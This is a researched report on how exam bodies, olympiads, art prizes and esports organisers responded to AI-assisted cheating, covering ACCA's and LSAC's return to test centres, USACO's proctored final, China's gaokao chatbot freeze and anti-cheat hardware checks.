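# How contests and credentials changed their rules after AI assistance became available

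## What contests and credentials certify, and how AI upset them

Contests and credentials are ways of finding out what people can do and letting others know. Chess federations publish ratings, universities award degrees, olympiads give medals, art societies give prizes, and professional bodies license doctors and accountants. People who rely on these results seldom watch the performance. An employer who sees a mathematics medal on an application infers that the applicant is unusually good at mathematics.

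That inference can be sound. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) studied the later careers of contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the world championship for school pupils, and found that those who excelled as teenagers were especially capable of advancing knowledge. But contestants from low-income countries later published 34 percent less than equally talented contestants from rich countries, so a medal is better evidence of ability than of later achievement.

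Economists call such a result a signal, after work by Michael Spence in 1973. Song Yao (2026) notes in *Stranded Credentials* that a signal lasts only while it stays correlated with what it certifies. AI weakens that correlation wherever it lets someone get the same result without the ability. Ansari (2026) argues in *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* that a university mark no longer certifies that the student did the thinking once a tool open to everyone can produce the graded work. Ansari cites a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 secondary-school pupils in which those with unguided access to AI did much better on practice problems but worse on an unaided exam in the same session. Anyone judging them by the practice problems alone would have wrongly concluded that AI had helped them learn.

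### Skill, assistance and evidence

The certified skill is the ability that people take a result, rating, prize or licence to show. For a calligraphy prize, it is control of the brush. AI assistance is software output that does part of the task a contest or credential is meant to test, so whether a program counts as assistance depends on the test. Translation software does the candidate's work in a language exam but usually not in a physics exam.

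Organisers can look for evidence of AI help in the product or in the process. Evidence from the product is whatever a judge can infer from the submitted work, answers or moves alone. *AI entries stripped of contest prizes as organizers improve screening* (Li, 2026) reports an example from southern China, where viewers noticed that the punctuation marks in a prize-winning calligraphy entry were all identical. Evidence from the process is what an organiser learns by observing or recording how someone makes the work, or by questioning the maker. For example, a teacher might ask a student to explain why an essay leaves out an obvious source.

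Kai Yao (2026), in *What Does the Credential Still Certify?*, points out that even a perfect detector of AI involvement would not show whether AI had replaced the skill being tested. One student may take criticism from a chatbot but still choose the problem, weigh the sources and decide on the revisions, while another may leave all of that to the chatbot. Both students used AI, but their essays support very different conclusions about what they can do.

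### A signal losing its value, and one that kept it

The clearest measurements of how AI made written work less informative about its writer come from the job market. In April 2023 Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short-term online work, gave some members a one-click tool that wrote cover letters tailored to the job advertisement. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, examined more than five million letters from around the launch. Before the launch, employers were more likely to contact applicants whose letters were well tailored. Afterwards the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52 percent. People who had written poorly tailored letters gained most from the tool, which narrowed the differences employers could see. Employers could not tell who had used it, and the correlation also fell for letters written without it, so workers who still tailored their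 own letters lost some of the benefit. Employers relied more on workers' records on the site instead, which may favour established workers over newcomers.

How much harm this does is less certain. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) used data from the same site to simulate the extreme case, a market in which written applications carry no information about ability. Employers in the simulation hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. In the real market, Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages in the months after the launch, though they call the result preliminary.

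Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, is the counter-example. It scores entrants' predictions against answers they cannot see, and it does not prohibit AI assistance. Song Yao analysed 444,698 individual participations and found that after chatbots arrived, recent medals kept most of their power to predict the holder's next result. (Medals more than a year old had predicted little even before then.) Polish does not help a wrong entry, which probably explains part of the difference from cover letters. But the medals now predict how well people perform with AI available. The data cannot show whether the holders' unaided skill has changed, because Kaggle never observes them without access to AI. The medals may still be good enough for an employer who wants results, but not for a body that has promised to certify unaided ability.

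### When capable AI reached each field

AI affected chess first. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and within about a decade ordinary computers were running chess engines, programs that find far better moves than any human can. Chess organisers have had about twenty years to adapt. Art prizes have had four years, because image generators, which turn a written description into a finished picture, reached the general public in 2022. ChatGPT, which writes prose, followed at the end of that year.

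Organizers of programming contests had even less warning. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, OpenAI (2025) tested its own models on simulated rounds of Codeforces, a website that runs live contests and rates its members much as chess does. GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, earned a rating of 808, in the 11th percentile of competitors. o1, the company's first full "reasoning" model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, reached 1673 and the 89th percentile. An early version of its successor, o3, reached 2724 and the 99.8th percentile. Results in live competition lagged a little behind. A system that OpenAI had specially prepared for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, the world programming championship for school students, placed in the 49th percentile.

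A year later, an OpenAI system finished ahead of all but five of the 330 human contestants at the same olympiad, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), and another solved all twelve problems at the ICPC, the university world finals. Google DeepMind's model solved ten, enough for second place among the university teams (Google DeepMind, 2025). In July 2026, at the finals of the Japanese contest AtCoder, OpenAI's system scored 8,300 points in the algorithm division, and the best human scored 4,300.

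Olympiad mathematics took a similar course. Google's system reached a silver-medal score at the IMO in 2024, after working on the problems for two to three days, and models from several companies reached gold level in 2025. In July 2026 two Chinese companies reported full marks, a score that seven of the 666 human contestants also achieved, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. By then the contest was no longer a demanding test of the software. During 2026 AI models also solved problems that no mathematician had been able to solve. The mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin said that "all the avenues of research I had are now gone", according to Japan Today's *AI challenges maths by solving the unsolvable*.

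However capable the software, it upsets a contest only if entrants can use it while competing. *What Does AI Do for Olympiad Students?* (Bradford, 2026), a high-school student's account, describes performance at proctored olympiads, where someone supervises the contestants, as more or less unaffected. That is one participant's impression, but it is what one would expect in an exam hall. School programming contests are more exposed. The Logic reported that pupils no longer have to leave the program in which they write their answers to cheat, because the coding assistant Copilot works inside it.

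### Why harder questions no longer help

When organisers know about a shortcut, their natural defence is to set harder problems. This works as long as there are problems that skilled people can solve in the time allowed and the software cannot.

*Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, which Hume published in January 2026, describes how problems that people solve better than AI became harder to find. Hume designed a take-home test for engineers at the AI company Anthropic, in which candidates make a program run faster on a simulated chip. They were free to use AI. By May 2025, more than half of them would have scored better by giving the whole task to Claude, the company's model. Hume then made a second version that started at the point where a newer Claude began to struggle. It lasted several months, until the next model matched the best human score within the two-hour limit. Claude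 could also handle a harder problem drawn from Hume's own work, because engineers elsewhere had written about similar problems and the model could draw on their experience.

The third version consists of odd puzzles in a tiny, artificial programming language. Early scores matched the quality of candidates' past work, but the test no longer resembles the job, and Hume concedes that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have". People with unlimited time could still beat the model, but few contests can offer unlimited time, and models have improved a good deal since.

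The AtCoder finals are stronger evidence, because the humans there were among the best in the world. *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), published in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that the organisers chose a problem for the open-ended division that was designed to help humans succeed, and that OpenAI's system won easily. In the algorithm division, the system solved two problems that defeated all twelve finalists. A problem hard enough to defeat the software would have defeated every finalist too, and a contest in which nobody scores cannot rank anyone. To protect the result, organisers therefore have to change either the conditions under which people compete or the claim they make for the winner.

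### What is at stake

How far they should go depends on what is at stake. People enter club chess and amateur game-making contests mostly for a fair match and the fun of it, so cheating mainly spoils their enjoyment. When there is prize money, an honest runner-up who loses to a cheat has a claim to it, but organisers can often put the matter right by withdrawing the award, as two Chinese competitions did in July 2026.

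A wrong decision about university admission or hiring is harder to correct. Places are limited, selectors weigh the result alongside other evidence, and a rejected applicant will rarely learn that someone else's score was produced by AI. In the licensed professions, the risk falls on people who did not take the exam. Patients rely on a doctor's licence because they cannot test the doctor themselves, and they may be harmed before anyone discovers that the doctor cannot do the work.

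Kai Yao would scale the burden to the stakes. Low-stakes coursework might need only a clear statement of AI use or a short reflective note. A credential with serious consequences might call for a secure demonstration of the skill, oral questioning of a sample of candidates, and an independent appeal. The appeal matters because mistakes in either direction do more harm when the stakes are higher. A false accusation may lose a hobbyist a place in a ranking, but it may end a trainee accountant's career. A result can also come to matter more than the organiser intended. Kaggle's members display their medals as professional credentials, and a pupil who entered an olympiad for pleasure may later list the result on a university application.

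### The responses, and where they part

Licensing bodies and olympiads mostly supervise the candidate, which is why the accountancy body ACCA has ended remote sittings for most of its exams. Organisers of video-game tournaments control the equipment so that forbidden software cannot run on it. Chess bodies also look for signs of help by comparing a player's moves with an engine's. Programming and security contests tend to ban AI and audit entrants. Codeforces, for example, prohibited AI-written core logic in 2024, The Decoder reported. Art, film and writing prizes require human authorship and ask entrants to disclose what software they used. Some organisers put human and AI entrants in different divisions, or give everyone the same AI. Others stop the contest. The Atari Homebrew Awards, for new games written for old consoles, ended after eight years (Chalk, 2026, *AI kills another coding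 competition*), and a student contest closed the same month (Parrish, 2026, *Student Game Development Competition Shut Down Because Kids Kept Submitting AI Slop*).

These responses rest on different answers to four questions. One is what counts as help. Most software now falls somewhere between a spell-checker, which few people object to, and a ghostwriter, which few would accept.

Institutions also disagree about whether finished work shows who made it. Chess bodies believe it sometimes does, but universities have grown doubtful. Chatbots produce credible answers to almost any written assignment within seconds, and AFP's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026) describes institutions turning away from detection software. In Ansari's sample of 55 policy documents, nearly half of them British, 23 took a position on detectors. Of those, 16 rejected detectors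 and one required them.

When evidence of cheating is uncertain, an organiser who demands near-certainty before punishing anyone will let some cheats beat honest entrants. Acting on suspicion instead means punishing some innocent entrants.

People will have AI at work, which raises the question of whether unaided skill still matters. Kai Yao argues that an institution cannot certify a human ability while letting candidates delegate that ability without restriction. Each institution still has to decide which abilities its certificate should cover.

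## Supervising the candidate: licensing exams and olympiad finals

The most direct way for a body to certify unaided ability is to watch the candidate work. Supporters of supervision argue that nothing else really shows who did the work, since a finished answer does not identify its writer and a camera in a candidate's bedroom covers only what it points at. In an exam hall, the organiser controls the equipment, checks each candidate's identity at the door and has an invigilator walk round the room. Candidates have no chatbot to consult there, so nobody has to decide whether an answer reads like AI writing.

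Supervision also lets the organiser keep the old style of question, the marking scheme and the pass mark, so an employer can still compare this year's results with those of 2019. It inconveniences every candidate equally, whereas detection software flags individuals, sometimes wrongly.

Most of the disagreement is about remote proctoring (remote invigilation in Britain), in which candidates work at home while a person or a program watches them through a camera and monitors their computer. Chess.com's Proctor software does something similar for online chess. Exam bodies hurriedly adopted remote proctoring in 2020, when the pandemic closed their exam halls, and many candidates came to prefer it. Several exam bodies have since decided that it cannot support the claims they make for their certificates.

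### ACCA's return to the exam hall

The most prominent of them is the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), which has 257,900 members and more than 500,000 students worldwide, according to The Accountant. ACCA introduced remote exams so that students could keep qualifying during lockdowns. In early November 2025 it emailed everyone who had sat one in the previous 18 months to say that the option was ending, according to *ACCA withdrawal of remote invigilated exams makes the national newspapers!* in PQ magazine.

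According to ACCA's *Withdrawal of remotely invigilated exams*, students in countries with an exam centre could no longer buy remote sittings of the on-demand exams, which they take on a date they choose, from 4 November 2025. Those who had already paid could use their bookings until they expired. The session exams, which candidates everywhere take in the same few days, moved into centres in March 2026. Students may still sit exams remotely in countries where ACCA has no centre, and a diploma in sustainability stays remote everywhere, presumably because less depends on it. ACCA argues that its checks will work better with fewer remote exams.

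Helen Brand, ACCA's chief executive, told the Financial Times that cheating methods were becoming sophisticated faster than ACCA could build safeguards, and that AI had brought the problem to a "tipping point", according to City AM's *Accountancy body reverts to in-person exams over AI cheating fears*. Her argument is about a trend, so it could be right even if few candidates had cheated so far. ACCA's explanation to students gives no figure for how many did. The public evidence is thin. The Decoder's *AI fraud forces world's largest accounting body to end online exams* repeats one student's story of a friend who had put exam questions to a chatbot, and some of the students whom PQ magazine quoted believed that remote cheating was common. Still, ACCA can see its own misconduct cases, and it probably didn't lightly give up something that many of its students valued.

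Cheating in professional exams was a problem before chatbots were in wide use. In 2022 the accountancy firm EY agreed to pay $100 million to settle American claims that its auditors had cheated in accounting exams and that the firm had then misled investigators. In the same year the British regulator called cheating in professional exams a "live" issue at the largest firms. With AI, a candidate who once needed a knowledgeable colleague or a leaked answer sheet can now get a competent answer even to a question that nobody has seen before.

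Some students told PQ magazine that they would watch whether pass rates fell after March 2026. *ACCA publishes June 2026 exam pass rates* (Umesh, 2026) reports that 119,662 students entered in June and completed 136,544 exams, with another 39,072 taken on demand. *ACCA releases September 2026 exam results* (Umesh, 2026) reports 102,263 entrants in September and pass rates from 41 percent in Advanced Performance Management to 54 percent in Taxation. Neither report compares these rates with those from before the change or gives the amount of misconduct ACCA found.

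Even a long series of pass rates would be weak evidence about remote cheating, because the "vast majority" of ACCA's students were already using centres. Suppose one candidate in ten sat the exam remotely, and one in ten of those passed only by cheating. Stopping that cheating would lower the overall pass rate by one percentage point, and a slightly harder paper could do the same. A better test would compare the same people's scores at home and in a centre, or the scores of remote and centre candidates with similar earlier marks.

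### The LSAT and the exams that stayed remote

The Law School Admission Council (LSAC) runs the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which American law schools use to select students. It moved the test online in May 2020 and from 2023 let candidates choose between taking it at home and at a test centre. In August 2025 it suspended the online test in mainland China after reports of widespread, systematic cheating, according to National Jurist's *LSAC to end remote LSAT starting August 2026 over security concerns*. Six months later it announced that nearly all candidates would have to take the test at a centre from August 2026.

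AI played a smaller part in the LSAT decision than in ACCA's. FindLaw describes cheating services that let people in other countries take the test on a candidate's behalf, and *Evolving How We Deliver the LSAT to Increase Test Security*, Krinsky's February announcement, does not mention AI. Exam halls appeal to organisers partly because they deal with human stand-ins and chatbots in the same way. Stopping a stand-in, though, depends entirely on the identity check, and FindLaw adds that test centres may have to improve theirs.

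Krinsky, an executive vice president at LSAC, reports that remote candidates were about 40 percent of the total but accounted for the majority of score holds, in which LSAC delays a result while it looks into a possible problem. A remote candidate was therefore at least about one and a half times as likely as a centre candidate to have a score held. Cheating may have been more common at home, or webcams and home internet connections may have produced more suspicious-looking recordings of honest people. LSAC does not say how many holds ended in a finding of misconduct. Whichever explanation is right, remote testing had a drawback, because a delayed score can harm honest candidates who are applying to law schools with deadlines.

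Other LSAC research suggests that remote cheating had not ruined the test. LSAC's *Interpreting Recent LSAT Score Trends* (2026) reports that the LSAT remains the best predictor of first-year law school grades, based on people who took it between about 2016 and 2024, when it was remote for much of the time. If a large share of the scores had been fraudulent, they should have predicted grades noticeably less well. But a correlation over tens of thousands of people can stay strong even if a few hundred cheated, and each of them may have taken an honest applicant's place. The data also end before the strongest models appeared.

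The first scores from the new arrangement were due on 26 August 2026, according to LSAC's *LSAT Inbox* (2026). A drop in these scores would be an uncertain measure of past cheating, because high scores had been growing more common for about seven years. LSAC attributes that rise to more free preparation material and to an increase from four test dates a year to eight, which made it easier to retake the test. LSAC has an interest in that explanation, but the rise began before the test went online.

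Bar examiners in the United States also moved from remote to in-person exams. GradPilot's *Is Remote Testing Ending?*, an article on an admissions-advice site, reports that roughly 30,000 people took the first remote bar exam in October 2020, and that the NextGen bar exam, introduced in July 2026, is designed to be taken in person. Brand's remark that very few high-stakes exams still allow remote invigilation seems about right for law and accountancy, though her own profession has exceptions. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales still lets candidates sit some exams online, even though it has said that reports of cheating are increasing. Kingsley Napley's *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026) explains that the Association of Taxation Technicians has also kept online exams, but explicitly bans AI in its rules and requires candidates to sit in front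 of a webcam, with disqualification among the penalties.

The argument for keeping remote exams is mostly about access. When the GMAT, a business-school admission test, went online in 2020, its owner said this would help disabled people and people who lived far from a test centre. In *Remote or in person, assessments must be secure*, Dalrymple (2026) argues that several layers of security can preserve that choice and keep the results credible. Dalrymple works for PSI, a testing company with a commercial interest in the question. ACCA and LSAC had both used several layers of security and concluded that they were not enough.

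### Distance, seats and disability

The access argument is strongest for students who live far from a centre. Students told PQ magazine that Northern Ireland had one ACCA centre and that Devon and Cornwall had none, and one expected a 280-mile round trip for every exam. ACCA has centres in more than 90 countries, but it grants its exception by country, so a student in Cornwall cannot use it however long the journey. Students also have to make the journey many times, because the qualification consists of a series of papers.

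LSAC's exception lets domestic candidates apply to sit the test remotely if they live more than 180 miles or three hours' drive from a centre with a free seat, according to its *LSAT Delivery Changes Coming Soon* (2026). LSAC checked the rule against the addresses of everyone who took the domestic test in November 2025 and found that 93 percent lived within an hour of a centre and 99.7 percent within three hours. This is good evidence that few Americans face a very long journey. It also means that the exception will help only about three candidates in a thousand, and that someone who lives two and a half hours away must drive five hours there and back. The student with the 280-mile round trip would probably have had to travel under LSAC's rule too.

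In-person testing requires the organiser to find enough seats. In August 2025, 26,559 people took the LSAT, 39 percent of them remotely, so moving the test in person meant finding room for some 10,000 more people in a single month. According to ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal*, LSAC set a target of more than 32,000 seats for August 2026. Registrations rose by about 5 percent, which would use up roughly a quarter of the margin over the 2025 total. A national surplus does not guarantee a seat in any particular town, but LSAC did plan for the demand before it ended the remote option.

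The registration fee rose from $248 to $253. ABA Journal does not link the increase to the move, and for a candidate who lives two hours from a centre, travel will cost more than the extra $5. Kingsley Napley, a law firm, asks whether professional bodies can keep paying for centres, invigilators and logistics indefinitely. But candidates bear much of the cost of supervision themselves, in fares, hotel rooms and days off work, so it does not appear in an exam body's accounts.

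Some disabled candidates need to work at home as an adjustment. Krinsky accepts that certain medical needs make a test centre impossible, and LSAC now decides case by case where each person with an approved adjustment should take the test. A candidate who needs a human reader, for example, will normally test remotely, because their talking would disturb other candidates in the room. The centres have common screen-reading, magnification and voice-recognition programs, and LSAC may allow a candidate to use a different one at home if it is compatible and raises no security concern.

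ACCA is stricter. Kingsley Napley lists medical needs among the grounds for a remote sitting, but on its own page ACCA responds to such needs by offering additional support inside its exam centres. That will suit someone who needs extra time or a separate room, but not someone who cannot travel to a centre. One disabled student had already asked in November 2025 what provision there would be.

The people a rule is meant to stop can also exploit its exceptions. ACCA therefore cancels the result, without a refund, if a student sits a remote exam in a different country from the one named in the booking. LSAC applies heightened security to its remaining remote candidates, including a human proctor who watches them in real time. Such supervision is easier to provide for a few hundred people than for the 10,000 who used to test from home in a busy month.

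### Supervising only the final

School olympiads have less money than accountancy bodies and many more casual entrants, so they have reason to limit supervision. The USA Computing Olympiad (USACO), a programming contest for school pupils, now concentrates its supervision on the last round. Each contest is a separate online round that pupils enter from home over a long weekend, and strong results lead to a training camp and a place in the national team.

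USACO tried a cheaper measure first. For the 2023-24 season, it added a ban on generative AI to its rules and introduced "certified" scores for Americans in platinum, the highest of its four divisions. To earn one, a pupil had to begin between noon and 12:15 p.m. Eastern time on the Saturday. Certified scores carried more weight than others. The common start time was meant to prevent pupils from learning the problems from a friend who had started on Friday.

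Having all contestants start at noon on Saturday does not prevent them from using AI. An opinion article in The Saratoga Falcon, a Californian school newspaper, says that GPT-5 can solve almost 70 percent of USACO's problems and that determined cheats were getting past both score certification and the software that detects copied code. It argues that they had raised the cut-off scores, which disadvantaged students who did their own work, and calls for in-person supervision. The article doesn't say how many contestants cheated, but it shows that some had stopped trusting the ranking.

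In 2025-26 USACO replaced the fourth online round with a proctored final, the US Open. Pupils competed in three online rounds in January and February, and USACO invited those with the best certified scores in the gold and platinum divisions to the final on 28 March. It chose the finalists who attend its training camp, and the four girls who represent the country at the European Girls' Olympiad in Informatics, mainly on their results in the US Open. It picks the team for the International Olympiad in Informatics at the camp. The organisers call the season "somewhat transitional" while they learn how best to run a proctored round.

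Promotion to USACO's platinum division used to be permanent, so a pupil who had cheated once could go on claiming it for years. At the start of the season, USACO moved nearly everyone in platinum back to gold to earn the place again. A student officer of a school programming club told Harker Aquila that this would weed out people who had got in through "one lucky contest", but pointed out that younger pupils in gold now had to compete with the demoted platinum members for promotion.

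Supervising only the final is a sensible way to save resources, but it protects some people better than others. A pupil who reached the US Open with AI's help will probably do badly there and miss the camp, but will still have taken an invitation from an honest contestant who just missed the cut-off. This hardly affects the choice of a national team, because the best four programmers in the country will usually clear the online cut-off easily, but it matters a great deal to a pupil who hoped to put an invitation to the final on a university application. USACO could reduce the harm by inviting more people than it needs, though it would have to supervise them all.

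### Fraud that an exam hall does not stop

Krinsky concedes that testing in centres is "not a panacea". One reason is that papers can leak before the exam. Schools run the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) under supervision, but the organisers send each school a digital copy in advance for staff to print, and The Saratoga Falcon reports that most of the papers at the two senior levels in the past five years leaked to some extent. In the latest edition of one of them, about 300 pupils got full marks, where about 50 would be normal. The writer infers cheating because the rest of the score distribution hardly moved, which is reasonable, since an easy paper should have raised other pupils' marks too. The award for the top 1 percent then required a perfect score, so strong pupils who made one mistake missed it.

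Exam papers leaked long before chatbots, but AI has made a leaked paper more valuable. Someone who obtained a hard mathematics paper the night before used to need a very good mathematician to solve it, but can now use AI on a phone. Supervision on the day cannot detect this, because the candidate writes the answers from memory. Organisers have to protect the questions as carefully as they watch the room, for instance by giving different groups different papers or releasing the paper everywhere at the same moment.

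Supervised exams also still produce ordinary misconduct. The council that runs school-leaving exams across the Caribbean recorded 128 irregularities among candidates in May and June 2026, up from 80, 54 and 36 in earlier counts, according to Jamaica Observer's *CXC raises concern over rising examination irregularities* (2026). An irregularity need not involve AI, and stricter invigilation would raise the count even if candidates behaved no worse.

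Invigilators also can't stop dishonest officials from changing scores. The former head of the office that runs the Arkansas bar exam faces 65 counts of tampering with public records, according to Law School Academic Support Blog's *Can the Scores Be Trusted?* (2026). Between July 2020 and July 2025, the official allegedly took points from some candidates and gave them to others to lift them over the pass mark of 270, and may have turned at least one pass into a fail. No court has yet tried the charges. If they are true, candidates may have sat a properly supervised exam and still received the wrong result. Supervision establishes who wrote the answers, but the public has to trust the rest of the process unless someone audits it.

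### Switching off the chatbots

China has added a second barrier against cheating, outside the exam hall. Its national university entrance exam, the *gaokao*, is most pupils' only route to a good university, and 12.9 million people registered for it in 2026 (Xinhua, *AI supports China's gaokao season, but comes with caveats*, 2026). Security inside the halls is already strict. The education ministry reminded candidates that bringing in a phone, smart watch or smart glasses counts as cheating, even if switched off (Shan, *AI can assist preparation for taking 'gaokao' exams*, 2026). The authorities also use signal jammers and software that looks for abnormal behaviour.

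In June 2025 China's main AI companies also restricted their own products. Ding's *Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam* (2025) reports that Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi suspended photo recognition during exam hours, and that both chatbots cited the fairness of the exam. Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao still accepted pictures but would not answer questions about a photographed test paper. City News Service's *AI Platforms to Restrict Exam Assistance Features During Gaokao* (2026) reports that Kimi rejected every image, while Doubao would still identify a landscape.

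The restrictions returned in 2026. In late May a Doubao representative said the app would suspend photo-based problem-solving, although the company had not yet received an official notice. Baidu said it had received no directive either. A few days later state television reported that the major platforms would block exam-related functions during exam hours but still answer everyday questions, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Also Pauses* (2026). On the first morning of the exam, two Southern Metropolis Daily reporters stood outside a school in Shenzhen and sent Doubao a picture of a mock paper (伍 and 霍, 2026, *高考期间禁用AI拍题答疑？*). On one phone the app replied that the function was closed for the exam, and on another it rejected the picture. Once the exam had begun, Yuanbao, Qwen and DeepSeek also refused. The test used only one picture on one day, but all four apps did what the companies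 had promised.

It is harder to say how much cheating the freeze prevents. A candidate would first have to get a camera past the search and a signal past the jammers, and some Chinese internet users asked why the restriction was necessary. *It's time our exams caught up with the future* (2025), a commentary from Singapore's NTU, also expresses doubt that closing real loopholes was the main purpose. Xie Yongjiang, a Beijing professor of internet law quoted by Shan, argues in effect that AI multiplies the damage from any remaining gap. With so many candidates competing for limited places, even a rare success disadvantages an honest pupil, and the freeze places little burden on the companies.

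Mothership's *China shuts down AI tools during national 'gaokao' exams to prevent cheating* (2025) noted that the 2025 restrictions also affected university students, who were not taking the gaokao. A few days of this each June are tolerable, but the same method would not work for ACCA's on-demand exams, which students take throughout the year and across the world, or for the LSAT, with its eight sittings. The suppliers would have to keep the function off for much of the year or recognise each exam's questions without having seen them. The method suits the gaokao because the whole country sits it in the same few days and because a handful of domestic companies, all attentive to the government's wishes, supply most of the chatbots. Even there, companies can switch off only software that runs on their own servers, not a model that a candidate's accomplice has already downloaded to a laptop.

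## Controlling the equipment: esports

Esports, or organised video game competitions, cannot do without computers, because everything a player does passes through one. Organisers can therefore inspect or supply the computer instead of judging whether a player's performance is suspiciously good. A very fast, accurate shot may come from talent, luck or software, and the shot alone rarely shows which. Forbidden software on the player's computer is much better evidence of cheating.

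Publishers own the games and police the ordinary matches that people play from home. Valve publishes Counter-Strike 2, and Riot Games publishes VALORANT and League of Legends. All three are games for two teams of five. Counter-Strike 2 and VALORANT are shooters that reward aim and quick reactions, while League of Legends depends more on strategy. Tournament organisers such as ESL, BLAST and the Esports World Cup write further rules for professional events. Many also adopt the codes of the Esports Integrity Commission (ESIC), founded in 2015.

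*How You Can Win Games and Reclaim Taskbar Space*, an article by Koskinas, a long-serving member of Riot's anti-cheat team, makes the fullest case for controlling the machine. Koskinas argues that each new AI model makes it easier to build a program that plays for someone, so Riot has to make it harder to enter a serious match with an untrustworthy computer. Koskinas calls the resulting checks a "proof-of-life" layer, though they give evidence about the computer, from which Riot infers that a person is playing unaided.

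### What each layer can detect

Anti-cheat software is the oldest layer of control. An ordinary program relies on Windows for information about what else is running, and if a cheat has altered Windows, that information will be false. Riot's system, Vanguard, therefore includes a driver that runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory and devices. Until June 2026, this driver always started with the computer so that it could detect whether anything had compromised the kernel before the game began.

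Vanguard has largely defeated cheats that load into the game itself. According to Koskinas, these cheats now account for less than about 10 percent of the matches in which Riot finds a cheat. People have begun to write cheats with AI coding agents, and many of these programs are unique to one user, which makes a list of known cheats less useful. Riot concentrates on the limited number of ways any cheat can get into the kernel. Koskinas warns readers that they will spend more to have an AI write a cheat than Riot will spend to ban them. But Vanguard's driver cannot reliably detect what happened before it loaded or what is happening on a separate device.

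Security features in newer computers close part of that gap. Secure Boot checks the signature of the program that loads Windows and refuses an altered version. The Trusted Platform Module, a security chip, gives the computer an identity that a banned player cannot easily change. In the latest version of Windows, the chip also keeps a record of every driver that has loaded since the computer started. Another component, the IOMMU, limits which parts of memory a plugged-in device can read, and Windows can check code before the kernel runs it.

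All this works only if the computer reports its own condition accurately. In December 2025 Mohamed, also of Riot, disclosed that some motherboards reported to Windows that a memory protection was active when it had not started properly. Asus, Gigabyte, MSI and ASRock all confirmed the fault in security advisories. Mohamed argues that if nobody had noticed the flaw, it would have defeated every company's existing defences against cheating devices that read memory directly. That is a large claim, and Riot has a product to defend.

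At live events the organiser can supply the computers and so know what is on them. In its handbook for the 2026 season, BLAST (2025) commits to supplying every player with the same model of PC, monitor and headset. Players bring their own mouse and keyboard, so the organiser still has to trust those devices. Players send in their settings a week beforehand, use only drivers from the manufacturer's official site, and may not add software once the tournament begins. Phones and smart watches are not allowed in the playing area, and officials may search players with metal detectors. For VALORANT, the Esports World Cup also provides the game accounts.

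In August 2024 an ESL official said that the company had no list of allowed or banned devices, according to Bo3.gg's *ESL plans to revise the rules on the use of peripherals* (2024). BLAST bans functions and names a few products only as examples. Banning functions is probably better than listing devices, because the same keyboard may be fair with a feature switched off, and a manufacturer can add a feature to keyboards that players already own.

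The last layer of control is recording, which matters most when people play from home. BLAST requires online players to keep a camera on and to upload a recording of their own view of the game within an hour of each map, the unit of play in a Counter-Strike match. It can also demand more camera angles or tell a player to remove spare screens from the room. ESL may require two live feeds that show the monitor, keyboard, mouse and surrounding area. A camera can reveal a second screen or a helper in the room, which Vanguard would miss, but somebody has to watch the footage, and it doesn't show what software is running on the computer.

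### The keyboards that timed a movement

The clearest precedent for the current rules on automation involved keyboards rather than AI. A Counter-Strike player who shoots while moving usually misses, so good players learn to stop abruptly by tapping the key for the opposite direction. Doing this well requires releasing one key at almost the same instant as pressing the other. In 2024 some keyboards, including models from Razer and Wooting, began to automate this timing. When the player pressed the second key, the keyboard ignored the first, even if it was still held down. Razer called its version Snap Tap.

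A few professionals adopted the keyboard feature. Esports.gg's *Valve ban Snap Tap and other movement automations in CS2* reports an analysis of match recordings that found four users at one event that year, six at another and two at a third. The keyboard made only one difficult movement easy, and the player still decided when to stop and where to shoot.

On 19 August 2024, Valve announced that it would no longer allow scripts or hardware automation that bypassed the game's core skills, which it identified as coordination and reaction time. Its test was whether a player was "automating multiple player actions from a single game input" (Valve, 2024). Valve's official servers began to detect the keyboard feature, and the company disabled in-game key bindings that combined several movements or attacks.

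The penalty was only removal from the match, and Valve was willing to impose it on suspicion alone. An honest player removed by mistake loses part of an evening. Valve handled another popular script, which helped players throw a grenade at the right point in a jump, differently. It changed the game so that everyone could make the throw reliably without a script, according to PC Gamer's *Valve says 'we've decided to draw a clear line'*. Valve evidently cared much more about testing whether players could time their movements than whether they could time that throw.

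ESL had allowed one of the Razer keyboards at the Esports World Cup that summer. After Valve's decision, ESL (2024) banned the feature at its in-person events, starting with the next one, and said online play would follow. It admitted that this would create "some inconsistencies until detection and ways to enforce are in place". ESL (2025) then rewrote its general rule on scripts to follow Valve's. BLAST now forbids "ignoring a pressed keyboard stroke if another is pressed afterwards", but still permits grenade-throwing scripts.

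### Advice during play

Valve's test covers devices that act for the player, but not a program that watches the match and tells the player what to do next, because the player still presses every key. Riot Games' *Third Party Applications* forbids both kinds of help, "taking actions on your behalf" and "drawing conclusions for you during gameplay". Neither rule mentions AI, so Riot does not have to decide whether a product counts as AI.

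Whether a coaching tool is allowed depends mostly on when it gives advice. For VALORANT, Riot Games' *Developer API Policy* rejects on-screen tools with live data that "would improve a player's performance immediately by altering player behavior", and gives "go here now" as an example. It accepts tools that help a player learn from one game to the next. An AI coach may therefore review a finished match and point out bad habits, but it may not give such advice during play.

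The ban also covers very simple aids. Overwolf, a platform for apps that run alongside games, tells developers not to display a countdown to the bomb's explosion in a live VALORANT match. Keeping track of the time under pressure is part of the game. For another of its games, VALORANT's developer, Riot Games, prohibits "products that bypass a skill test for the player", including tests of how well someone can follow several things at once. Riot does let products highlight an important decision if they offer several choices, which leaves a grey area.

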